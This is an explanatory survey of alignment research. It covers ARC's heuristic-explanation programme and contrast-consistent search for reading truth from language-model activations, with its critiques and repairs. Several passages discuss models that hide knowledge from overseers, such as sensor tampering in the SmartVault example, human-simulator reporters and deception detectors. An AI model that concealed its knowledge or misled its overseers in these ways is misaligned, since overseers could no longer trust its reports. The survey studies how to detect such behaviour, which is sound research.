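Suppose *X*, *Y* and *Z* each have average 0 and variance 1, so that their squares average 1. *X* and *Y* have a covariance of 0.9, as do *Y* and *Z*, but nobody has calculated the covariance of *X* and *Z*. If it is treated as zero, the estimated average of (*X* − 2*Y* + *Z*)² is 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, which is impossible because a square can't be negative. Using 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 instead gives a possible answer, 0.42. For larger groups of quantities, however, the authors knew of no fix that avoided an exponential slowdown. They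 also did not want to simply replace negative estimates with zero, because this discards the information behind them and can break linearity.

The list does not require every argument to improve the estimate, because valid arguments sometimes make it worse. Suppose three numbers are each +1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that one of them is +1 raises the estimate to 1. If the other two are −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has made the estimate less accurate. Someone who chooses which facts to reveal can deliberately make an estimate worse in this way.

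A debate between two people with opposite aims does not prevent biased selection of arguments. For example, a long sum in which a third of the terms are +2 and the rest are −1 totals about zero. But if one debater reveals a +2 each turn and the other a −1, the estimate rises by 1 every round. Christiano and colleagues still thought estimators could help show which arguments are valid, but an automatic search for explanations would have to avoid selecting arguments in a biased way.

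### Errors that an estimator cannot predict

The list of properties had not led ARC to an estimator, so ARC looked for further requirements. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proposed that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

Their running example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 through 120. Before any calculation, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the average is 4.5 and the estimate for all twenty is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A proof that the second is 4 lowers it back to 90, and after all twenty proofs it equals the true sum, 78.

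Before seeing the first proof, the estimator should expect its next estimate to be 90 on average. If it expected a higher number, it should already have raised its estimate. The authors called this property iterated estimation:

G(G(*Y* | Π) | Π′) = G(*Y* | Π′)

Here Π′ is a subset of the arguments in Π. The rule is modelled on the law of iterated expectations, which implies that a rational person can't expect to change their mind in a particular direction. A related property, error orthogonality, requires the estimator to estimate zero correlation between its errors and its guesses about other quantities. If they were correlated, adding some multiple of another guess would improve the estimate.

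An estimator could satisfy the first rule trivially by recognising questions about its own output and repeating its current estimate. It is also hard to check whether a complicated program follows either rule. ARC therefore considered a requirement that someone could test from outside the program. The estimator's errors had to average out to zero over a known collection of problems and be uncorrelated with a chosen set of simple predictors.

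This proved hard even for a standard problem in statistics, estimating the average product of several quantities that jointly follow a bell-curve distribution. Christiano and colleagues showed that computing an accurate estimator of the simplest, linear kind is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to an arbitrary logical formula. Computer scientists widely believe that no efficient algorithm can do this. Approximate accuracy is feasible under certain assumptions about the predictors, but Christiano and colleagues left the general case open. Their result does not rule out a useful estimator, but unless that belief is wrong, no efficient algorithm can meet this one natural standard exactly.

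### Neither a proof nor a story for people

The comparison with formal proof became more concrete in 2024, when Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others published work that ARC had supported. They trained a very small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest of several numbers, and then wrote proofs that it achieved some minimum accuracy. A proof that checks every possible input gives the best guarantee but is very long, while a proof that accuracy is at least 0% takes one line. Between these extremes, proofs that use more of the network's structure can be shorter for the same guarantee.

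Hilton (2024), in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, concluded that such proofs would not work for large networks. A proof has to allow for every way the network's parts might interact, including ways that have nothing to do with the behaviour in question, and each one weakens the guarantee. Suppose researchers find a neuron that detects curves in an image and feeds a second curve detector. To prove what the second neuron does, they would have to rule out any other neuron that cancels the signal. In a heuristic explanation, they could assume that there is no such neuron until someone points one out. ARC produced a heuristic explanation for the small transformer, and its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds did.

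Interpretability researchers make the same assumption informally, but they often want explanations that people can understand, which ARC did not require. For GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion parameters, ARC would have accepted an explanation with just as many. It hoped that gradient descent could find the explanation while training the model. But ARC also wanted explanations to pass a formal test, which an explanation that satisfies a researcher might still fail.

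Explanations can also be much larger than the systems they explain. The rules of the Game of Life can be written in perhaps 200 bits, but an explanation of some pattern might depend on a particular arrangement of 250 cells. ARC argued that an arrangement can have a large effect only if it appears often enough in the simulation, so a search that uses as much computation as the simulation should find it. ARC thought it plausible that a similar argument holds for trained networks, but had no proof and no clear counterexample.

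Primality testing gave an example of how the hope might fail. To check whether *n* is prime, the Fermat test picks a random smaller number *a* and checks whether *aⁿ* leaves the remainder *a* when divided by *n*. Primes always pass. Most composite numbers usually fail, but a few, such as 561, pass for every *a*. They pass for a different reason than primes do, and someone who knows only this test can't tell them from primes. Mathematicians knew the Fermat test long before they found better ones.

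A predictor might forecast normal footage for two different reasons, with no efficient way to tell which one applies. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* pointed out that every penalty in the 2021 report would then fail, because they were all designed to give honest answers a low loss, which doesn't help if gradient descent cannot learn to recognise tampering. Christiano guessed a 20% chance that some precise version of "different mechanisms are always distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out this problem.

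ARC anticipated the complaint that its approach was a "shell game" that moved the whole difficulty of alignment into the search for explanations. It replied that finding an explanation is a well-posed search problem once researchers have defined what an explanation is, whereas nobody can yet state much of alignment precisely. That would be real progress, but researchers would first need the definition, and even a well-posed problem may be intractable. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano put the chance that finding explanations is tractable below 50%. He said that ARC had recently spent little time on using explanations to define training goals, because finding them was probably the main bottleneck.

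### Surprise accounting

To search for explanations automatically, one needs a score that says how good each one is. Hilton proposed surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first term grows with the number of details in the explanation that could have been different. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour remains given the explanation. Both are in bits, and an event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of surprise. A lower total is better, so listing every case separately doesn't improve an explanation's score.

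Hilton's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. It looks random but always outputs TRUE. Without an explanation, each of the 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs has an even chance of giving TRUE, so the surprise is 256 bits. Each row below adds one observation to those above it.

| Observation | Bits in the explanation | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
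| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate gives TRUE for three of its four possible inputs, so noticing the last gate adds one bit to the explanation and removes almost 150 bits from what is left to explain. The pattern of NOT gates adds another 15 bits and, on its own, removes barely more than that. But together the two observations show that one half of the circuit always outputs the opposite of the other, so one of them is TRUE for every input and nothing remains to explain. In this case the best explanation is also a proof, but for a scrambled function such as a cryptographic hash, the best explanation might just treat the output as random.

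The score also gives a way to judge whether a network has simply memorised its answers, since a list of the answers is a good enough explanation if no other has a lower total. Hilton hoped to set up a general explanation with adjustable parameters and use gradient descent to minimise its total surprise while the model itself was being trained, but left out many details of how this would work. Counting one bit for the OR gate, for example, assumes that the only alternative was an AND gate. ARC acknowledged that this choice was somewhat arbitrary, and that the same problem stood in the way of a general definition.

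### The 2024 overview and its best critic

*A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, published in October 2024, presented ARC's whole programme as a diagram. Heuristic explanations were meant to support both ELK and "alignment robustness", meaning that an AI system keeps trying to do what its operators want when it meets unfamiliar inputs. They were meant to help detect anomalies and estimate the probability of rare, dangerous outputs. ARC was no longer pursuing most of the approaches in its 2021 report. It ran some experiments, mainly to develop and test theoretical ideas rather than to find out how real systems tend to behave.

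Many problems remained unsolved. Surprise accounting was still informal. ARC did not know how to concentrate an explanation on potentially catastrophic behaviour, or how to keep the search from biasing the estimates. Some weights might have no explanation except that they match an average learned from experience, such as the value of a queen relative to a pawn in chess. The worst-case standard also required every possible behaviour to have an explanation, which ARC called the "no-coincidence principle". In late 2022 ARC had expected significant progress on a definition within six months. Two years later it still had no definition, though it had a better account of what was missing.

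One commenter on the overview liked the research but questioned whether a theory of independence was the foundation for interpretability, anomaly detection and ELK, as ARC's diagram presented it. The commenter thought ARC had only loose associations, not results, to support this. They compared ARC to Stephen Wolfram, who hopes to derive all of physics from simple grid-based programs, and thought assumptions about independence might likewise be useful without being the basis for understanding networks.

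The commenter also asked for examples from real networks, such as what to treat as independent in a network that generates the random-looking texture of a cat's fur. ARC had no proposal. Surprise accounting could measure the quality of an existing explanation, but the commenter saw no account of how it would lead to new understanding. The commenter also doubted that mathematics built to cover every conceivable system would be right for trained networks, which probably have special properties that make them easier to analyse. In physics, theorists had often found the right simplifications by starting from observed systems.

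An ARC researcher replied that this was probably the best critique of the agenda since work on heuristic explanations began, and admitted that the reply did not fully answer the critique's central concern. The researcher was comfortable defending the broad aim of explaining networks mathematically, but thought the most specific version of ARC's programme was probably too narrow and that ARC had focused on it too much. ARC had since moved towards less specific ideas and was trying out explanations on toy networks. The researcher also pointed out that interpretability had rarely beaten simple baselines on practical tasks. The commenter thought this was the wrong test for a young science, since by that standard Darwin would have deserved no credit until breeders used his ideas to improve crops.

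The critic is right about the evidence. ARC's worked examples in 2024 were a circuit Hilton had designed and a transformer small enough for others to write proofs about, and neither shows that the method would work on a network with knowledge its overseers lack. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, ARC adopted the more concrete goal in 2025 of outperforming random sampling at understanding a network's outputs.

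## Contrast-consistent search, the first experiment on finding truth without labels

In December 2022, a month after ARC described its turn to explanations, researchers outside ARC published *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022), an experiment on real language models. They tried to answer yes-or-no questions from a model's activations alone, without training on correct answers or using the model's own answers. Collin Burns was then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley.

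Like ARC, Collin Burns and his coauthors worried that training on human text or human ratings would teach models people's errors. They cited ELK, but ARC had treated it as a theoretical, worst-case problem, and they wanted to see how far they could get with existing models. They thanked Christiano for discussions.

The method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a clear-cut statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false. Burns and colleagues expected that few other properties a language model represents would follow this rule, so they might find truth by searching the model's activations for something that does.

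### From questions to scores

CCS starts from contrast pairs, each made of two texts that ask the same question but end with opposite answers. For the film review "I loved this movie", both texts ask whether the sentiment is positive or negative. One ends with "positive" and the other with "negative". One answer must be right, but the method has no information about which.

The model reads both texts, and the researchers record its activations at the end of each. These differ partly because the texts end in different words and partly because only one text is true. To remove the effect of the words, CCS subtracts from each activation its average over all texts with the same ending. Suppose an activation averages 5 over texts ending in "positive" and 2 over texts ending in "negative". A pair with the values 5.3 and 1.7 then becomes 0.3 and −0.3. The subtraction works best when each answer is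 right about half the time, as in Burns and colleagues' datasets, which they had balanced. If "positive" were nearly always right, subtracting the averages would also remove much of the difference between true and false.

A linear probe then turns each set of activations into a score between 0 and 1. Write *p⁺* for the probe's probability that the first text is true and *p⁻* for its probability that the second is. Without labels, training can't reward the probe for being right, so it minimises this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

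loss = (*p⁺* − (1 − *p⁻*))² + min(*p⁺*, *p⁻*)²

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second measures confidence and is small only when the probe gives at least one of the texts a probability near zero.

| *p⁺* | *p⁻* | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
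| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The confidence term penalises a probe that always answers 0.5, which is perfectly consistent but useless. The consistency term is still needed because a probe could satisfy the confidence term by calling everything false. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, describe the goal geometrically as finding a flat boundary that passes halfway between the two members of every pair.

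To answer a question, CCS averages *p⁺* and 1 − *p⁻*. In the top row of the table this gives (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85, so the answer is the first completion.

As the bottom row shows, swapping the two probabilities doesn't change the loss, so a probe that gives every true statement a high probability does as well as one that gives every false statement a high probability. Burns and colleagues measured accuracy on each test set under both interpretations and reported the higher figure. This uses the correct answers, though only to make one binary choice, and it means that CCS can never score below 50% on a test set, whereas prompting can.

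They also sketched a way to tell which group is true without labels. Suppose the probe puts "cats are mammals" and "22 + 59 = 237" in opposite groups. Joining the two with "and" gives a false statement, so whichever group the probe puts that statement in is the false one. This requires a model that understands such combinations, and they didn't use it in their evaluations.

### How well it worked

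Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets, which covered the sentiment of reviews, news topics, whether one sentence implies another, story endings, common sense and general questions. They took 1,000 examples from each dataset, or 500 if it had no more than that, and phrased each task in about nine ways. For comparison they used zero-shot prompting, which means asking the model the question without worked examples and taking the answer it gives the higher probability. They calibrated this baseline so that each model gave the two answers equally often, which raised the baseline's accuracy by about 5 points.

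| Model | Calibrated zero-shot accuracy | CCS accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% |
| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% |

The average leaves out the sixth model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Much of the 4-point average gain came from T5, and the other four models gained just under 2 points on average. A probe trained with correct labels reached 83.7%, so CCS improved on prompting by about a quarter as much as a supervised probe did.

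CCS was also less sensitive to the wording of the question. The standard deviation of accuracy across phrasings fell from 6.1 points to 3.2. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on the other datasets, which is evidence that CCS does not merely learn some quirk of each dataset.

For ELK, the accuracy figures matter less than whether the probe can be right when the model's answers are wrong. To test this, Burns and colleagues preceded each real question with several others that had absurd answers, one of which placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon. They hoped the models would imitate the pattern and answer wrongly. The added questions had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

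This result is hard to interpret. Burns and colleagues found that the prefix had much the same effect when its answers were correct, so it may have lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy because the text was unfamiliar, not because the model was imitating falsehoods. There was also some evidence of imitation: with the prefix, which contained several numerical answers, the model gave numbers a high probability even when judging film reviews. The result also depended on which half of the network was probed. The figures above come from UnifiedQA's encoder, which reads the input. In the decoder, which writes the answer, CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, about as much as prompting did. Schouten and colleagues later found that irrelevant text can also affect such probes.

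A less ambiguous test used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words. The researchers placed the proposed answer in the middle of the text and read the activations at the end, where the model's output should contain little information about the answer. CCS reached 93.7% accuracy on Amazon reviews, compared with 71.6% for predictions based on the output. CCS could therefore find information that was not clear from the output, though nothing in the model's training had rewarded hiding information.

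### What the probe was picking up

Two simpler methods did almost as well as CCS. One subtracts the activations for one completion from those for the other and finds the direction in which these differences vary most. It has no consistency or confidence term, and it averaged 70.1% accuracy. Burns and colleagues took this as a sign that truth stands out strongly in the activations. The result also suggests that much of the success came from the contrast pairs, which hold nearly everything constant except the answer and whether it is true.

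*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) casts doubt on the original account of the loss. It trained probes on Llama-2-7b, a language model from Meta, with a slightly modified confidence term. On five datasets where CCS scored between 87% and 100%, dropping the consistency term left accuracy between 81% and 100%, while dropping the confidence term cut it to between 60% and 70%. Preventing the useless answer of 0.5 by other means did not restore the accuracy, which suggests that the confidence term does more than prevent that answer.

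Their explanation is that the confidence term pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. Along a direction where they hardly vary, every score is close to 0.5, so the scores are consistent whatever the direction represents. In a good set of contrast pairs, truth is often among the high-variance directions, so the confidence term helps the probe find it. But the term would also draw the probe to any other feature that varied more. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found no label-free method that was reliable on datasets with such features.

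The probe's accuracy also depended on its random starting weights. Burns and colleagues trained each probe ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss. Schouten and Bloem got accuracies from 49% to 90% over thirty starts on a dataset about whether one description of a picture supports another.

### The part of ELK that the experiment tested

The experiment showed that people can sometimes get a fairly accurate reporter without labelling anything, and that the reporter can use information missing from the model's output. Before this, it wasn't obvious that a label-free method would do better than chance.

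But people knew the answer to every question in the ten datasets, so a direct translator and a human simulator would have had the same accuracy. The misleading prefix distinguishes a model's outputs from its internal representations, but not those representations from what a human would believe, because a well-informed person would also reject the claim about the moon.

In a companion essay for alignment researchers, Burns guessed that the models of the time represented roughly what a human would say is true, and had no separate representation of what was actually true. If so, CCS had found something like the human simulator, and there was no direct translator for it to find.

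The experiment left out other parts of the problem too. It barely tested ontology identification, because the models had learned from human text and the questions used everyday concepts. None of the models had been set up to lie. Burns and colleagues also noted that CCS works only if the model can evaluate whether a statement is true and does so while reading it, but they did not know when models meet this condition.

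### Burns's argument for more capable models

In the essay, Burns gave reasons to expect that the approach could scale to models that know more than people, assuming the models do not actively disguise their internal representations.

Much of the method's appeal was that it needed no labels. Human feedback works while people can check the answers, but that success doesn't show how well it will work once they can't. A method that never uses human judgement treats questions the same way whether or not people can answer them, so its success on questions they can answer is better evidence of how it will do on the rest. Burns later worked with Wen, Ankner and colleagues on *Unsupervised Elicitation*, which introduced a method for training the model itself without labels.

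The argument then assumes that a superhuman model would represent truth at all. Burns imagined giving it a list of very hard questions with correct answers, followed by a new question of the same kind. A good predictor of text should continue with another correct answer if it can. To do that, it has to represent whether the text so far is true, much as language models already represent whether a review is favourable.

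The model would presumably also represent what people believe, and CCS might find that instead of the truth. Burns expected only a handful of such truth-like features, because a model would gain little from routinely computing what, say, Bill Gates would think of every sentence. Researchers could run CCS repeatedly, each time requiring a feature uncorrelated with those already found, until they had listed them all. Burns imagined that choosing the right one would take between one and three bits of information, enough to pick from two to eight candidates.

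To tell the feature for human beliefs from the feature for the model's own view, researchers would test both on questions where people have no opinion. The first should give answers near 50%, while the second should give confident ones. A reader objected that people can be confidently wrong, as they would be in the SmartVault when the footage falsely shows a diamond. Burns replied that researchers can avoid such cases at this step because they pick the test questions. Once they had identified the right feature, they would apply it to cases where people are deceived. This relies on the same feature representing the model's view in both kinds of case.

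A critic raised a stronger objection to the expectation that there are few candidates. Suppose a model has a separate activation for each fact, equal to 1 for the statement and −1 for its negation. A probe can add these activations together, giving each one either sign, and every choice of signs produces confident, opposite answers on every pair. Ten facts allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such probes, and a hundred allow about 10³⁰. The critic thought this exact arrangement unlikely, but expected real models to store groups of facts, such as claims that one political party accepts, which a probe could recombine in a similar way. Somebody replied that a network's size limits how many features it can compute. That limit applies to the features a network uses, but a direction can have a low CCS loss whether or not the network uses it.

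A researcher working on ELK questioned how much the absence of labels matters. If a linear probe can read truth off a model, the researcher argued, then an honest reporter is simpler than almost all the bad reporters in ARC's 2021 report, and training with labels and a penalty on complexity should find it too. The researcher saw the main uncertainty as how simply a model represents truth, especially about things that no human understands, and thought a simple representation more likely than not, at least for some time after models surpass people. Burns put the chance at 75% to 80%, though much of that estimate depended on the possibility of adjusting a model's prompts or training to produce such a representation.

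## Objections to unsupervised truth probes, and the replies

Burns expected a model's activations to contain only a few features that behave like truth, so that one to three bits would pick out the right one. Three months after the CCS paper appeared, *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) tested this and several other claims on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, two of the original models. Roger used only datasets on which a probe trained with correct labels scored at least 90%, so missing information could not explain a failure.

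### Random probes and twenty directions

A single CCS probe trained on all the datasets together was about as accurate as a separate probe for each. This was one result in CCS's favor, since it showed that the method finds something the datasets have in common.

Probes with random weights and no training averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets, which made the trained probes' accuracy look less impressive. The scoring rule raises the random probes' scores, because researchers reverse the answers of any probe that scores below 50%. Burns agreed that random probes were the right baseline, but replied that going from 75% to 95% removes four-fifths of the errors. Burns also doubted that random probes do this well on most models and datasets.

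Roger counted the truth-like directions by training a CCS probe, then a second at right angles to the first, and so on up to twenty. Accuracy barely fell; on UnifiedQA, it was 92% for the first probe, 91% for the second, and declined only slightly after that. Combinations of these probes often worked too, so Roger estimated that singling one out would take at least 20 bits of information.

Burns answered that many directions can amount to one feature. If every true statement has the activations (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one has (−1, −1, …, −1), each activation separates the two groups perfectly on its own, but they all carry the same information. Twenty directions are a problem for Burns's plan only if the probes disagree about which statements are true, and Roger did not measure how often they did. Roger found that removing one direction, the difference between the average true and the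 average false activations, reduced all probes to about 50% accuracy. Burns took this as a sign that there was just one truth-like feature, but the evidence is weak, because a reader constructed artificial data with two independent features that behaved the same way.

The probes were also less consistent than one would expect from their training. On new questions the CCS loss was sometimes above 0.2, which is the loss of a probe that answers 0.4 to everything (0.4² + (0.4 + 0.4 − 1)² = 0.2). Such probes often rated both answers to a question as true, or both as false. They could still be accurate, because CCS scores an answer by averaging its probability with one minus the probability of the other answer. If a probe gives the right answer 0.99 and the wrong one 0.9, the combined score is (0.99 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.545, which still favours the right answer. Burns cared more about accuracy than loss,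 and pointed out that a method without labels can train on the questions one wants answered. But if inconsistent probes can be accurate, their accuracy may come from something other than consistency.

### What the contrast pairs contribute

Scott Emmons argued in May 2023 that most of CCS's performance seemed to come from the contrast pairs. Principal component analysis (PCA), the variance-based method in the original paper, had nearly matched CCS without using its loss.

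The two methods are also more alike than they look, for a reason that Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, set out. Let *X* and *Y* be the values of the two texts in a pair along some direction, after subtracting the averages. Then

Var(*X* − *Y*) = E[*X*²] + E[*Y*²] − 2E[*XY*]

The first two terms are large when the values are far from zero (confidence), and the last term adds to the total when the values have opposite signs (consistency). So PCA favours confident, opposite scores without any reference to logic. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) found that CCS and PCA gave the same answer to individual questions more often than two independent methods of equal accuracy would.

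Although this doesn't make the probes less accurate, it removes a reason to trust them on questions nobody can check, because a direction can have high variance for many reasons unrelated to truth.

### Adding the word "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested truth probes on negated sentences. They used Meta's LLaMA 30b and began with a type of probe that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained on labelled statements about topics such as animals, cities and inventions.

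Depending on the layer, these probes were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts they had not seen in training. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%. The probes had apparently learned a feature that correlates with truth in simple affirmative sentences but not elsewhere.

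CCS did no better. Given pairs made of a statement and its negation, it reached a very low loss but only 50% to 57% accuracy. At the last layer, the probe gave affirmative sentences an average score of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, so it was mostly detecting the word "not". Subtracting each group's average should have prevented this, but this probe had a hidden layer of 100 neurons and could therefore use differences between the groups that a linear probe can't. Levinstein and Herrmann got similarly poor accuracy with other set-ups, so the failure is real, but their explanation may not apply to the linear probes that Burns and colleagues used. Levinstein and Herrmann accepted that preparing the data better might fix this particular problem.

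Their conceptual objection would remain. For any statement *x* and any property *P*,

Pr(*x* and *P*) + Pr(not *x*, or not *P*) = 1

A probe for "true and commonly believed" is exactly as consistent as a probe for "true". Requiring the probe to obey all the other laws of probability would exclude some properties but still leave many besides truth. Labels have a similar weakness, because people can label only statements they agree on, and "true", "easy to verify" and "accepted by scientists" describe nearly the same ones among those. This is the same problem as ARC's human simulator, though the argument here comes from the philosophy of belief.

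Levinstein and Herrmann also asked when a probe's output counts as the model's own belief. They imagined an investor whose uncle is always wrong about stocks. The investor makes excellent forecasts by reversing the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts, as one can tell from the stocks he buys. They adopted three conditions from other work: the activations must carry information about truth, the model must use them for its task, and it must be possible for them to be wrong. A probe's accuracy is evidence only that the first condition holds.

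This matters less for ELK than it might seem. Someone who wants to know whether the diamond is in the vault could rely on a source that is always wrong, by reversing its answers. Farquhar and colleagues took the same practical view, that something in the weights makes the model's predictions succeed and we would like access to it. It still matters somewhat whether the model uses the feature, because there is less reason to expect an unused feature to stay accurate in new situations.

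In August 2023, *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reported a narrower problem, that CCS can fail when true and false answers are unbalanced in the training data. Anyone using the method on questions without known answers would need some other way to know the balance.

### Any yes-or-no property can have a perfect loss

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the most thorough case against CCS. They had hoped to use it to build a deception detector that would compare what a model knows with what it states.

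They first proved that the CCS loss does not single out truth. Take any property *h* that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest. Define a probe by *p⁺* = *h* and *p⁻* = 1 − *h*. Its loss is zero, the lowest possible, and its answer to every question is *h*. Suppose the questions are about film reviews and *h* is the opinion of a character called Alice:

- Alice thinks the review is positive: *p⁺* = 1, *p⁻* = 0, loss = (1 − (1 − 0))² + min(1, 0)² = 0
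- Alice thinks the review is negative: *p⁺* = 0, *p⁻* = 1, loss = (0 − (1 − 1))² + min(0, 1)² = 0

The review's real sentiment appears nowhere in the calculation. Alice could be wrong every time, or toss a coin.

A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. It starts with any trained probe and, on every question where the probe's answer differs from *h*, replaces both scores with one minus their value. A pair scored 0.9 and 0.2 becomes 0.1 and 0.8. The two scores should sum to 1, and their sum goes from 0.1 too high to 0.1 too low, so the penalty for inconsistency is unchanged. The penalty for lack of confidence is also unchanged if the original loss, which counted only scores near 0 as confident, is corrected to count scores near 1 as well. The new probe then has the same loss as the old one and reports *h*.

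Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that the theorems show only that such probes exist, not that a linear probe can represent them or that training will find them. The probe that training finds depends on the model, the prompt and the optimiser, and the loss gives no reason to expect it to be the one for truth, so experiments were needed to find out which it was.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues used the language models Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5-11B, and a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. They trained each kind of probe from 50 random starting points.

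In the simplest test, they randomly added "Banana" to the end of half the film review prompts and "Shed" to the other half. With ordinary prompts, probes on Chinchilla's activations classified the reviews well. With the added words, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes could tell banana from shed with 100% accuracy. PCA and k-means, a standard clustering method, also found the random word.

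A reader was puzzled by this result, since both texts in a pair end with the same word. A probe that simply detected "Banana" would give both the same score and have a high loss. One of the paper's authors replied that CCS had learned a combination of the random word and the proposed answer:

| Proposed answer | Random word | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Banana | 1 |
| Negative | Banana | 0 |
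| Positive | Shed | 0 |
| Negative | Shed | 1 |

The two scores in each pair are confident and opposite, and the resulting answer is "yes" for banana and "no" for shed. Subtracting the averages removes the proposed answer from the activations, but leaves the combination of proposed answer and word if the model represents it separately, as Chinchilla seems to. Removing every such combination would remove truth too, because a text here is true when the proposed answer matches the sentiment of the review.

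Real data is unlikely to contain randomly inserted words like "banana", so the next test used an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of each review. The probes on Chinchilla predicted Alice's opinion but not the review's sentiment. Stating the opinion once was enough for Chinchilla and T5-11B, but Farquhar and colleagues had to repeat it about five times to get a similar effect in the instruction-trained model.

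In a subtler version, the task was to choose the topic of a text, and the prompt left out Alice's answer for that text. Worked examples showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies while staying accurate on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly kept giving the right answer, as did all the methods on the instruction-trained model.

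Farquhar and colleagues warned in a footnote against concluding from these results that CCS finds a simulated character's beliefs, which would be close to finding a human simulator. When the prompt states Alice's view, the probe might only be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice. The researchers had also looked for the beliefs of political groups, using statements on which such groups hold mistaken views, but the probes they found were mostly inconsistent and had low accuracy.

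Their last test added no distraction. They asked Chinchilla about common misconceptions, with or without an instruction to take each question literally and avoid popular myths. The instruction raised the accuracy of the unsupervised probes. Farquhar and colleagues argued that such wording should make no difference if the probes were detecting the model's knowledge. One could object that the instruction changes what the model works out, not just what the probe finds. Laurito and colleagues later ran a similar test on Mistral-7B. A probe trained with correct labels scored 81% with or without the instruction, while the instruction raised the accuracy of CCS from 66% to 76%. So the information was present in both cases, and the wording changed how prominent it was.

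### Removing the distraction

Laurito and colleagues tried to repair the method by removing salient features, meaning properties that stand out in the activations, before training the probe. Their repair, Cluster-Norm, averages the activations of the two texts in each pair, which should cancel whatever differs between them, including truth. It then clusters the pairs by these averages and subtracts the mean activations within each cluster, whereas CCS subtracts the mean activations over the whole dataset.

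In the banana experiment, this should produce one cluster for each random word. Within the banana cluster, the combination of "Banana" and "positive" is the same for every text that proposes "positive", so subtracting the average removes it. Truth still varies within the cluster, so the subtraction doesn't remove it.

The table shows accuracy on Mistral-7B. The first two rows are for film reviews, and the other two are for general claims, many of which involve common misconceptions.

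| Test | CCS | CCS with Cluster-Norm | PCA | PCA with Cluster-Norm | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53% | 77% | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | 56% | 77% | 68% | 69% | 85% |
| General claims | 66% | 65% | 66% | 66% | 81% |
| General claims with the instruction | 76% | 76% | 79% | 79% | 81% |

Cluster-Norm restores much of the accuracy that probes lose to distracting features, though accuracy barely improves for PCA in the test with Alice. The method does not reduce the effect of prompt wording, where there is no separate distracting feature to remove. It also does not distinguish a model's knowledge from a simulated person's, as Laurito and colleagues acknowledged.

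The method also assumes that the average of a pair contains nothing about the right answer, which they thought needed more study. A model might well represent "this is a positive review" in the same way for both texts. If the clusters then followed sentiment, the method would remove information about truth as well as the effect of the word "banana".

Their replication weakened the original criticism a little. Alice's stated opinion often interfered with the probes, but less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. The anti-capitalist version had no such effect on any of the three models they tried, and standard CCS remained accurate. CCS therefore fails more easily on some models than on others, although the proof applies to all of them.

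Schouten and Bloem later fixed a different fault, the probe's dependence on its random starting weights. They replaced training with an equation that can be solved exactly, and got similar accuracy. But the exact solution can still pick out the wrong feature.

### One constraint among several

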